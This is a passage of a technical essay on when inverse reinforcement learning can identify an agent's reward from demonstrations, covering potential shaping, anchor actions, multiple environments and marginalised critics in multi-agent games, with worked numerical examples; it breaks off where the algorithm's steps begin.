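# Identifying Agents' Rewards from Demonstrations: What a Marginalised Value Function Determines and What Regularisation Chooses

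## Learning rewards from behaviour: the setting and the terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also named its central difficulty, degeneracy, which means that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

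Identifying an agent's reward from its behaviour is harder when several agents share an environment. A driver's gain from pulling out at a junction depends on what the other drivers do at that moment, but the driver has to decide based on what they usually do. A record of such decisions therefore gives information only about the reward averaged over the others' actions, and many different rewards have the same average. A method that returns a single reward must choose one of these, so anyone who uses the result needs to know how much of it came from the data and how much from the method's choice.

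### Why infer a reward

Someone who only wants to reproduce a behaviour can use imitation learning, which skips the reward and fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. Such a model becomes unreliable when the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasting models. People's decision rules change when their environment changes, so predicting behaviour in a new environment requires the rewards behind those rules. These must be the agent's actual rewards, not just ones that fit the observed behaviour.

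*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a good example from work by Gillingham and colleagues on Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world for so long that past data contained little variation to learn from. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish consumers wanted from their cars, then computed how those consumers would behave under other tax rates.

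Another, more practical motive is that many people can demonstrate how to scramble an egg or choose a pleasant route home, but it is hard to write down a good reward for either. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that writing rewards by hand is even harder with more agents, because each may have its own goals.

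Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work and treats building reward models from human data as necessary for alignment. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) object that fine-tuning a model on expert answers leaves no explicit objective to inspect or optimise. They inferred one from the demonstrations, using a few named features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. A small model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised the figure to 85.8%. The improvement suggests that the inferred reward was useful, but not that it was the reward the demonstrators had. Because that difference matters when auditing a model's objectives,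 Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one.

### Decision processes and games

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A, with sizes |S| and |A|. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10.

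A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes a and follows π from then on, so that

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a],

where E averages over the next state. An action can thus be attractive because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good. The two cases can look exactly alike to an observer, and Cao and colleagues regard telling them apart as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

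A Markov game extends the model to n agents who act at once. Agent i chooses a_i, the others choose a_-i, and agent i receives the joint reward R_i(s, a_i, a_-i). Both this reward and the transition probabilities may depend on every agent's action. Each agent has its own reward and its own policy π_i(a_i | s), and the agents draw their actions independently after seeing the state. If every agent has |A| actions, a full table of one agent's joint reward has |S| × |A|^n entries. With five actions per agent, that table has 25 entries per state for two agents and 625 for four.

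In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) test their method on a small game of this kind. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid, and each earns a reward of 1 for collecting a gem of its own colour. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but the agents can collect them only when both stand on purple gems at the same time.

The problem arises even when each agent makes only one choice. Suppose an agent can step on a purple gem, which gives a reward of 6 if its partner also steps on one and 0 otherwise. The partner steps on one with probability 0.2. The game has one state and ends after this choice, so the joint action-value equals the joint reward. Someone who watches many rounds can estimate how often each agent steps on a gem, but never sees the rewards.

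### The soft model

An agent that maximises its value in the usual sense always takes the best action in each state, unless actions tie. This is a poor model of real demonstrators, who may act differently in the same state. It is also a poor basis for inferring rewards, because we can't tell from the agent's choices how close in value the other actions were.

The usual remedy is entropy regularisation. On top of the reward, the agent receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), where λ is called the temperature. The entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a given state and highest when it takes all actions with equal probability.

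At temperature 1, the agent in state s chooses probabilities q_a to maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) − Σ_a q_a log q_a. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, makes log q_a equal to Q(s, a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. The rest follows by substitution, and the whole model comes down to three equations:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)  (the Boltzmann policy)

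V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)  (the log-sum-exp value)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]  (the soft Bellman equation)

Here V and Q include the entropy bonuses still to come. Suppose a state offers two actions with action-values 2 and 0. The agent takes the better one with probability 0.88, and the state is worth 2.13, which is the average action-value of 1.76 plus an entropy bonus of 0.37. Taking logarithms in the first equation gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). An observer who knows the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 can therefore recover the difference of 2 between the action-values, but not the action-values themselves.

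At other temperatures Q/λ takes the place of Q in the exponentials, and the value becomes λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ). With the same two action-values, the agent would take the better action 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. Dividing every reward by λ turns the general model into the one with temperature 1, so fixing λ = 1 only chooses the unit in which to measure reward. (Yu and colleagues and Haynam and colleagues use λ for the inverse quantity, a rationality parameter that multiplies Q. At 1 the two conventions agree.)

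Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness in their choices for its own sake. Economists' dynamic discrete choice models don't assume that they do. In these models, the agent privately sees a random bonus for every action at each step and takes the action with the highest total value, bonus included, so its choices look random only to an observer who cannot see the bonuses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this model obeys the same equations as the one in which agents value randomness, with the temperature set to 1, and that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

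In a game, the best policy for one agent depends on the other agents' policies, so an equilibrium replaces the optimum. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Yu and colleagues object that this assumes agents never take a suboptimal action. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the soft counterpart, the quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. In this equilibrium, every agent follows a Boltzmann policy and values each of its own actions by averaging over the actions the others take. That averaged action-value function is the marginalised critic. For two-player zero-sum games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equilibrium by adding an entropy bonus to each player's objective.

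### Identifiable rewards and feasible rewards

Cao and colleagues work out what an analyst could learn by watching a soft agent forever. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the share of visits to s on which it takes action a converges to π(a | s), and similar counting gives the transition probabilities. With unlimited data, the analyst would therefore know the policy and the environment exactly, but nothing else. A reward is identifiable if this knowledge and the stated model of the agent determine it uniquely.

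In practice, the definition of identifiability nearly always allows for some named class of harmless changes to the reward. For instance, if a reward is identifiable "up to a constant", the analyst can determine the differences between rewards but not their overall level, because adding the same number to every reward does not alter the policy. Potential shaping is a larger class of such changes. It adds a function of the current state and subtracts that function's discounted expected value at the next state.

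When the reward is not identifiable, the demonstrations are consistent with a set of rewards, called the feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, credit this idea to Metelli and colleagues (2021). If the expert is optimal, a reward belongs to the set when no policy earns more under it than the expert's. All rewards in the set are equally plausible candidates for the true reward, and further demonstrations in the same environment will not narrow the set to one, however many are collected.

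The feasible set also depends on how the analyst models the agent. For the same policy, assuming a strictly optimal expert gives a different set from assuming a Boltzmann policy. In a game, the set contains the rewards under which the observed policies form an equilibrium, so it also depends on the type of equilibrium.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows how large the set of feasible rewards can be under Nash play. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and the analyst sees both always hunt stag. The analyst can infer only that the first hunter's reward for stag is at least as high as for hare when the other hunts stag. The first hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare could take any values, including ones that make stag the better choice whatever the other does.

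Freihaut and Ramponi turn to entropy-regularised games instead, where every action has positive probability and the record covers every combination. They also expect regularisation to make the equilibrium unique, which is true of zero-sum games but not of games in general. One counterexample is a two-player stag hunt in which hunting stag yields 6 if both players do it and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always yields 3. At temperature 1, this game has three symmetric quantal response equilibria, in which each player hunts stag with probability 0.07, 0.5 or 0.93. Having several equilibria is tolerable when inferring rewards, because the data show which one the agents are in. It is more of a problem when predicting play in a new game.

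### Two meanings of regularisation

Entropy regularisation is an assumption about the agent. A reward regulariser is something else: a penalty that the analyst puts on the learned reward in order to prefer some candidates to others. Both appear in the objective that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, take as their starting point, which looks for the reward r and policy π that solve

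max over r, min over π:  E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The first two terms compare the reward the expert collects with the reward a rival policy π collects. The term H(π) is the rival's discounted entropy, which counts in its favour because agents are assumed to value it. The inner minimisation finds the strongest rival for a given reward, and the outer maximisation finds a reward under which the expert does as well as possible against the strongest rival. The last term, ψ(r), has no counterpart in the agent's own problem. Garg and colleagues consider versions of ψ that cap the size of the reward, limit how sharply it can vary, or penalise its square.

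If the entropy assumption is wrong, the analyst has misdescribed the agent, because the same reward leads to different choice frequencies at different temperatures. The analyst cannot detect this mistake from behaviour in a single environment while the reward is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that at any fixed positive temperature, every policy that gives all actions some probability is optimal for some reward.

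A choice of ψ can be convenient or inconvenient, and it can be too strong, but it is not true or false in this way. As the weight on a squared penalty grows, the learned reward shrinks towards zero and the corresponding policy moves towards choosing actions uniformly at random, whatever the expert did. With a light enough penalty, the fitted policy stays close to the expert's, and ψ mostly determines which reward the analyst reports among those that fit the expert's behaviour.

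Haynam and colleagues regularise rewards at two points. The regulariser φ acts on the averaged reward that each marginalised critic implies, and β acts on the joint reward that they then fit to those averages.

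## Why one agent's behaviour fits many rewards

Ng and Russell noted that a constant reward explains any behaviour. If an agent earns the same whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the one the analyst observed. Even when rewards vary, behaviour does not determine their scale, because multiplying them all by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of scale and the constant reward as matters of representation. They compare choosing a scale to choosing between dollars and cents. No amount of observation can rule out the constant reward, so they require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. They want to remove "experimental unidentifiability", which arises because two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in the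 environment the analyst watched but different behaviour in others.

In the soft model, an agent with a constant reward chooses uniformly at random, so any visible preference rules that reward out. Once the temperature is fixed, the choice frequencies also depend on the reward's scale, so the scale is no longer free. Some ambiguity remains, and its size is known exactly.

### The theorem for soft choice

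Suppose the analyst knows the policy π, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The Boltzmann policy gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The analyst knows the first term and could compute the other two from V, but cannot infer V from behaviour. Every reward that fits the behaviour therefore has this form for some function V of the state.

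The converse also holds: every function of the state gives a reward that fits. Pick any function v and use it in place of V to define a reward r. If the next states have values v(s′), the soft value of the current state is

log Σ_a exp(r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]) = log Σ_a π(a | s) exp v(s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for r. It is also the only solution. If two solutions differed by at most Δ, their discounted expectations would differ by at most γΔ. A log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the solutions themselves would differ by at most γΔ. As γ is below 1, Δ must be zero. The agent's value function under r is therefore v, and its policy is exp(Q − v), which equals π.

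Cao and colleagues proved this for entropy-regularised agents in 2021, but economists had reached the equivalent result earlier. Kang traces it through John Rust's work on dynamic discrete choice to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two utility functions that produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor can differ only by a term built from a function of the state.

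Counting gives the same answer. There are |S||A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies |A| − 1 independent probabilities per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. This leaves |S| dimensions of the reward undetermined. With 100 states and 5 actions, 400 independent probabilities constrain 500 rewards, leaving 100 dimensions undetermined.

These free dimensions are exactly potential shaping. Take two rewards that fit the same policy, with value functions V₁ and V₂, and subtract one formula from the other. The log π terms cancel, which leaves

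r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where Φ = V₂ − V₁.

Shaping changes when the agent receives its reward. In each state s, the agent gains Φ(s) and loses the discounted value of Φ at the next state. It regains that amount when it reaches the next state, so the terms cancel along any path, and the discounted total changes only by Φ at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. For a soft agent in a fixed environment, no other change to the reward preserves the policy.

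Different functions Φ always produce different changes to the reward, so these changes have exactly |S| dimensions. One dimension is a harmless constant shift, because setting Φ to c in every state raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. The other |S| − 1 dimensions change how rewards compare across states and actions.

### A worked example

Rust's best-known application is about when to replace a bus engine. In a simplified version, the engine is either new or worn. Each period the owner either runs it, which leaves it worn in the next period, or replaces it, which leads to a new one in the next period, whatever its current state. The discount factor is 0.9. The analyst sees that the owner runs a new engine 90% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time.

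There are four unknown rewards and two independent probabilities, so the analyst can freely choose the values of the two states. The table shows the rewards that result from three such choices.

| | V(new) = 0, V(worn) = 0 | V(new) = 2, V(worn) = 0 | V(new) = 23.03, V(worn) = 21.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a new engine | −0.11 | 1.89 | 3.65 |
| Replace a new engine | −2.30 | −2.10 | 0 |
| Run a worn engine | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.45 |
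| Replace a worn engine | −0.69 | −2.49 | 0 |

The owners in all three columns behave the same way but have different rewards. In the left-hand column, a new engine has no lasting value, and the owner replaces a worn one half the time because running and replacing it pay the same. In the middle column, replacing a worn engine costs 1.80 more than running it. The owner still replaces it half the time because a new engine is worth 2 more next period, and the discounted gain of 1.80 offsets the extra cost.

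The rewards in the left-hand column are the logarithms of the choice probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly choose these rewards when they assume that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Such methods treat the demonstrator as myopic. Their rewards fit the behaviour as well as any others, but they differ from the actual rewards of a bus owner who plans ahead.

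### Continuous spaces and actions never taken

The theorem above assumes finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as positions on a road and steering-wheel angles. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and its reward may vary from step to step. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary changes on sets of states and actions with probability zero.

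How much the second part adds depends on whether the actions are finite or continuous. With finitely many actions, a soft agent takes every action in every state it reaches, so the only actions it never takes are in states it never reaches. No other policy could reach those states from the same starting point either, so the extra freedom matters only if the agent later starts somewhere else. With continuous actions, any single action, such as an exact steering angle, has probability zero, so its reward can be anything without affecting the behaviour.

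Finite data make the inferred reward unreliable for rare actions, even when their probability is above zero. The formula uses the logarithm of the probability, so mistaking 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 1,000 changes the inferred reward by 2.3.

### What a perfect maximiser leaves open

Behaviour reveals much less about the reward if the agent always takes the best action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) classifies the remaining ambiguity for several models of behaviour. It builds on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which compared sources of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, by the changes to the reward that leave each kind of data the same.

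For rewards that depend on the state and action, both the perfect maximiser and the soft agent fit one formula:

r(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)] − g(s, a).

In both models, ψ can be any function of the state. For a soft agent, g(s, a) equals −log π(a | s), which the analyst knows. For a perfect maximiser, g is zero for optimal actions and can be any positive number for the rest. Skalse and Abate call the resulting changes to the reward optimality-preserving transformations.

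If every state has a single optimal action, the perfect maximiser's behaviour leaves |S| values of ψ and |S|(|A| − 1) gaps free, for a total of |S||A|, the number of rewards. The behaviour supplies only inequalities, which narrow the range of possible rewards without reducing its dimension. If a bus owner always ran new engines and always replaced worn ones, all four rewards could still vary independently within these inequalities, whereas the soft owner's behaviour leaves two free dimensions.

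If a diner choosing among three dishes always orders the fish, the analyst learns that fish is best but nothing about how the other two compare. If the diner instead orders fish 70% of the time, pasta 20% and soup 10%, the soft model puts fish 1.25 above pasta and pasta 0.69 above soup. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that soft behaviour determines how every pair of policies ranks in the environment where the analyst observed it. Optimal behaviour guarantees this only if the environment has one state and two actions. It may not even determine which policies are optimal, because a perfect maximiser may always choose the same one of several equally good actions.

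All of this extra information comes from mistakes. The soft model assumes that the worse a mistake is, the rarer it is, according to a known formula. If the diner gets soup only when the waiter mishears, the 0.69 is meaningless. Skalse and Abate call it unrealistic to assume that data come from exactly such a policy, and they devote much of their paper to how far behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

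Their classification uses "maximal causal entropy" for the soft policy and "Boltzmann-rational" for an agent that applies the same exponential formula to a perfect maximiser's action-values. Both policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward. They also let the reward depend on the next state, so the analyst has the further freedom to raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward stays the same. This freedom vanishes for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

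### Fixing the payoff of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, whose payoff the analyst already knows in every state. By convention this payoff is zero. In Rust's application, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang notes that the model specifies the cost of a new engine, so the analyst does not estimate it from the data.

Write a_s for the anchor action in state s. Its reward is zero, so the formula for r becomes an equation for V alone:

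V(s) = −log π(a_s | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a_s].

Each state gives one such equation, so there are as many equations as free dimensions, |S|. The equations have a unique solution, by the same shrinking argument as for the soft Bellman equation. Once V is known, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the engine example, a new engine stays new if the owner replaces it, so V(new) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(new), which gives V(new) = 23.03. For a worn engine, V(worn) = 0.693 + 0.9 × 23.03 = 21.42. The right-hand column of the table lists these values. The analyst concludes that the reward for running a new engine is 3.65 higher than for replacing it, and the reward for running a worn one is 1.45 higher.

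Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, and no behaviour in a single environment can contradict it. But the anchor can still be wrong about the agent's actual reward. If replacing an engine costs 2 in both states, every entry in the column is too high by 2, which is harmless. But suppose that replacing a new engine is free and replacing a worn one costs 1. The true reward for running a new engine is then 4.55, and an analyst who assumed that both replacements were free would understate it by 0.90. The analyst therefore needs to know how the anchor's payoff varies from state to state, even if its overall level is only a convention.

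### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some tasks suggest a reward that depends only on where the agent is, such as a bonus for reaching a destination. Two such rewards that fit the same behaviour still differ by Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a], but this difference cannot depend on the action, so the expected value of Φ at the next state must be the same for every action. If only constant functions have this property, the analyst can determine the reward up to a constant.

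Let P(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The condition is that stacking the differences P(a₁) − P(a₂), P(a₁) − P(a₃) and so on vertically gives a matrix of rank |S| − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. This means the agent's actions must affect where it goes in sufficiently varied ways.

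Unlike the anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. The bus example satisfies the rank condition, because running and replacing lead to different states. But with a state-only reward, the two actions would differ only in the engine they leave for the next period, and that difference is the same whether the current engine is new or worn. The owner would then be equally likely to run a new engine and a worn one. The observed probabilities of 90% and 50% rule out a state-only reward, as one might expect when replacing an engine costs money.

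Adversarial IRL, the single-agent predecessor of Yu and colleagues' method, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Here g is meant to capture the reward and h the shaping. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, an exact solution makes the score equal to log π(a | s), which the analyst could have found by counting the expert's choices. To separate g from h, the method needs a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and exact convergence; if any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

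The same reasoning applies to other restrictions on the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and tolls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, apart from changes on sets of probability zero, behaviour leaves the weights undetermined only in directions where a combination of features amounts to potential shaping. These directions do not depend on the true weights, so the analyst can check for them in advance. With a few features and many states, there may be no such directions. The result holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

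### The same reward in two environments

An analyst can observe an agent with the same reward in two environments instead of restricting the reward. The environments must differ in their transition probabilities or discount factor. Each gives a formula for r, and setting the two formulas equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, which are the state values in both environments.

Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the transition matrices in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors, and I the identity matrix. For each action a, form the block

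[ I − γ₁P₁(a)   I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix has 2|S| columns, and its rank always falls at least one short because no behaviour reveals a constant added to every reward.

If only the discount factor differs, the requirement simplifies to the rank condition for a state-only reward, which is that the stacked differences between the transition matrices must have rank |S| − 1. The engine example meets this condition. Suppose the analyst also observes an operator who has the owner's reward but must hand the bus back at the end of the period, so that γ₂ = 0. This operator compares only immediate rewards, and would run a worn engine 50% of the time under the left-hand column of the table, 86% under the middle column and 81% under the right-hand column.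 An analyst who observed 86% would choose the middle column, up to a constant.

It would also let us test whether the reward is shared. With a new engine, the same operator should choose to run it 98% of the time, and any other figure would mean that the two people have different rewards or choose at different temperatures. The whole approach assumes a shared reward, but that assumption may well fail here, since someone who owns a bus and someone who borrows it could care about different things.

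A deadline can also make the reward identifiable, without a second agent. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a fixed number of steps can determine the reward, again up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent's choices change as the deadline approaches, because less of the future remains, and those changes let the analyst separate immediate rewards from later ones. For example, observing the choices of many bus owners is enough if each starts with a new engine and plans to scrap the bus after two more choices.

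Even when the rank condition holds, two environments that barely differ give poor estimates. For example, discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 produce almost the same policy, so the analyst must infer the values from tiny differences. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the equations amplify errors, and Rolland and colleagues warn that a small error in an estimated transition matrix can change its rank. An analyst who can choose the environments can do better. Amin and Singh prove that, for perfect maximisers with state-only rewards, a learner free to design the transitions needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover everything about the reward except its scale and an added constant.

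Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the reward, even up to a constant, if part of the state evolves on its own, unaffected by the agent's actions or by the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices are typical examples. A bonus for sunny days adds the same reward, now and later, whichever action the agent takes, so it never changes the agent's choice. An analyst who gets the bonus wrong will therefore still predict the agent's choices correctly in any environment where the agent can't affect the weather.

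## What a marginalised critic is and how it is learned

For a single agent, the choice probabilities come from an action-value function Q(s, a), also called a critic. A joint critic Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i) extends this to a Markov game by giving agent i's value for every combination of actions. It does not determine a policy, because agent i has to choose before it sees what the others do. The value of each of its actions therefore depends on how likely the others are to take each of theirs, and those probabilities depend in turn on agent i's policy.

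In the stag hunt described earlier, the game ends after one choice, so the joint critic is just the table of rewards. With these rewards, the game has three symmetric equilibria at temperature 1. Stag is worth 0.42, 3 or 5.58 on average, depending on the equilibrium, and hare is worth 3. A hunter's policy follows from these averages, which the table alone does not determine.

An analyst could learn policies alongside joint critics and force the two to agree. Haynam and colleagues instead learn the averages directly, in a method they call Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL). Agent i's marginalised critic is

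Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_-i(a_-i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i),

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions and π_-i(a_-i | s) is the probability that they take a_-i. In the one-choice gem game, suppose the agent's alternative to a purple gem is a gem of its own colour, worth 1. If the partner goes for purple with probability 0.2, as before, the marginalised values are 1.2 for purple and 1 for the agent's own colour, and at temperature 1 the agent tries for purple 55% of the time. If the partner's probability rises to 0.5, the values become 3 and 1 and the agent's figure rises to 88%, although the joint critic is the same.

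Game theorists use the same average in one-shot games. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) defines a marginalised reward this way and notes that computing it requires the current policy of every other player.

### From equilibrium to a single-agent problem

The derivation of MAMQL starts from an equilibrium condition. Each agent follows a Boltzmann policy that responds to the others' actual policies:

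π_i(a_i | s) = exp(λ Q̄_i(s, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(λ Q̄_i(s, b)).

Here λ is the rationality parameter, the inverse of the temperature. Haynam and colleagues credit the condition to Yu and colleagues, but it is closer to McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, which Yu and colleagues use as a starting point. In the equilibrium that Yu and colleagues propose, each agent responds to the others' current actions rather than to an average over them.

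The right-hand side contains only agent i's own critic, Q̄_i, so each agent's policy follows directly from its own critic. With a joint critic, the right-hand side would contain the other agents' policies.

The next step is to find the equation that Q̄_i satisfies. Take λ = 1 for now. The joint critic obeys

Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i) = R_i(s, a_i, a_-i) + γ E[V_i(s′) | s, a_i, a_-i],

where V_i(s) is the average of Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i) − log π_i(a_i | s) over everyone's actions. Only agent i's own entropy appears, because the agent values randomness in its own choices and not in other people's. Averaging over the others' actions turns Q_i into Q̄_i, and substituting the Boltzmann policy then gives V_i(s) = log Σ_b exp Q̄_i(s, b), just as for a single agent.

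Now average both sides of the equation for Q_i over the others' actions. The result is the marginalised soft Bellman equation:

Q̄_i(s, a_i) = R̄_i(s, a_i) + γ Σ_s′ P̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) V_i(s′).

R̄_i is the marginal reward, the average of R_i over the other agents' actions, and P̄_i is the same average of the transition probabilities. The equation has the form of the single-agent soft Bellman equation, with R̄_i and P̄_i in place of r and P. Each marginalised critic is therefore the optimal soft action-value function of an ordinary Markov decision process, created by holding the other agents' policies fixed. Freihaut and Ramponi make the same reduction and call this process the induced MDP.

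In Haynam and colleagues' driving environment, for example, a car earns 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision. Suppose that a car pulling out arrives at once if the other driver slows down, and crashes otherwise. If the other driver slows 90% of the time, pulling out has a marginal reward of 1.4 and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the other driver slows only 60% of the time, the marginal reward is −0.4 and the probability of success is 0.6. The driver pulling out faces a different induced problem in each case, although the road and the joint reward are the same.

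All known results for a single soft agent now apply to R̄_i. The analyst learns about the joint reward only through this average, which gives one equation for each combination of state and agent i's own action.

Solving one induced problem gives a soft best response to the policies the analyst holds fixed. *EvoQRE* (2026), which models drivers in traffic simulations, stresses that an equilibrium requires every agent's policy to be such a response to the others' policies. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium, their policies meet this requirement, and an analyst who knew those policies exactly could solve the agents' problems one at a time. MAMQL has to learn all the policies together, so each update to one agent's critic changes the problems the others face.

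### The weight on entropy

For values of λ other than 1, the published derivation needs a correction. Haynam and colleagues put λ in the exponent of the policy but leave the entropy term in V_i unweighted. The logarithm of the policy is log π_i(a_i | s) = λQ̄_i(s, a_i) − log Σ_b exp(λQ̄_i(s, b)), and substituting it into the value function gives

V_i(s) = (1 − λ) Σ_b π_i(b | s) Q̄_i(s, b) + log Σ_b exp(λQ̄_i(s, b)).

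This is the formula in the paper, and it reduces to the usual log-sum-exp at λ = 1. At any other λ, it is the value of a policy that isn't optimal. An agent that gives entropy a weight of 1 should choose actions with probability proportional to exp Q̄_i, whatever λ is. With action-values of 2 and 0 and λ = 2, the policy takes the better action 98% of the time and has a value of 2.05, while taking it 88% of the time would give 2.13.

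The remedy is to weight the entropy by 1/λ. Since (1/λ) log π_i equals Q̄_i minus (1/λ) log Σ_b exp(λQ̄_i), the terms in Q̄_i cancel and leave

V_i(s) = (1/λ) log Σ_b exp(λQ̄_i(s, b)),

which is the highest value that any policy can reach at that weight. *EvoQRE* states this equivalence as a proposition. Freihaut and Ramponi also weight the two consistently, as does *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which derives the same averaged Boltzmann policy for agents with a common value function.

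Without the correction, a given critic implies the wrong marginal reward. The error is γ(1 − 1/λ) times the expected entropy of the agent's choice at the next state. At λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the inferred reward for an action that leads to a state with two equally attractive options is 0.31 too low. No matching term appears at the current state, so the error is not potential shaping, and an agent with the inferred reward would in general behave differently from the demonstrator.

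Fixing λ = 1 avoids the problem and loses nothing, since it only sets the unit for each agent's reward. Yu and colleagues also leave the entropy unweighted in their general definition, but they fix λ = 1 before proving their results. MAMQL's listed inputs do not include λ, and its critic loss comes from Garg and colleagues, who assume a temperature of 1. The slip therefore probably affects the generality of the derivation but not the experiments.

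It is also unclear what Q_i includes. Haynam and colleagues call it the true expected discounted return, which would normally mean rewards only, but their value function includes future entropy bonuses. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) treats the rewards-only version as a separate concept, the agent quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, an agent behaves as though a different player made each of its decisions, and each player values entropy only in its own choice. The two versions agree when the game ends after one choice, but in longer games they assign different rewards to the same critic. Excluding the bonuses from Q_i raises the reward for the action leading to two equally attractive options by 0.62 at λ = 1. MAMQL's Bellman equation is correct only if Q_i includes the bonuses.

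### The algorithm and its one-sample estimate

MAMQL trains two networks for each agent, one for the marginalised critic and one for the joint reward. Its data are expert transitions (s, a, s′) that record which agent took which action. Each round has three steps:

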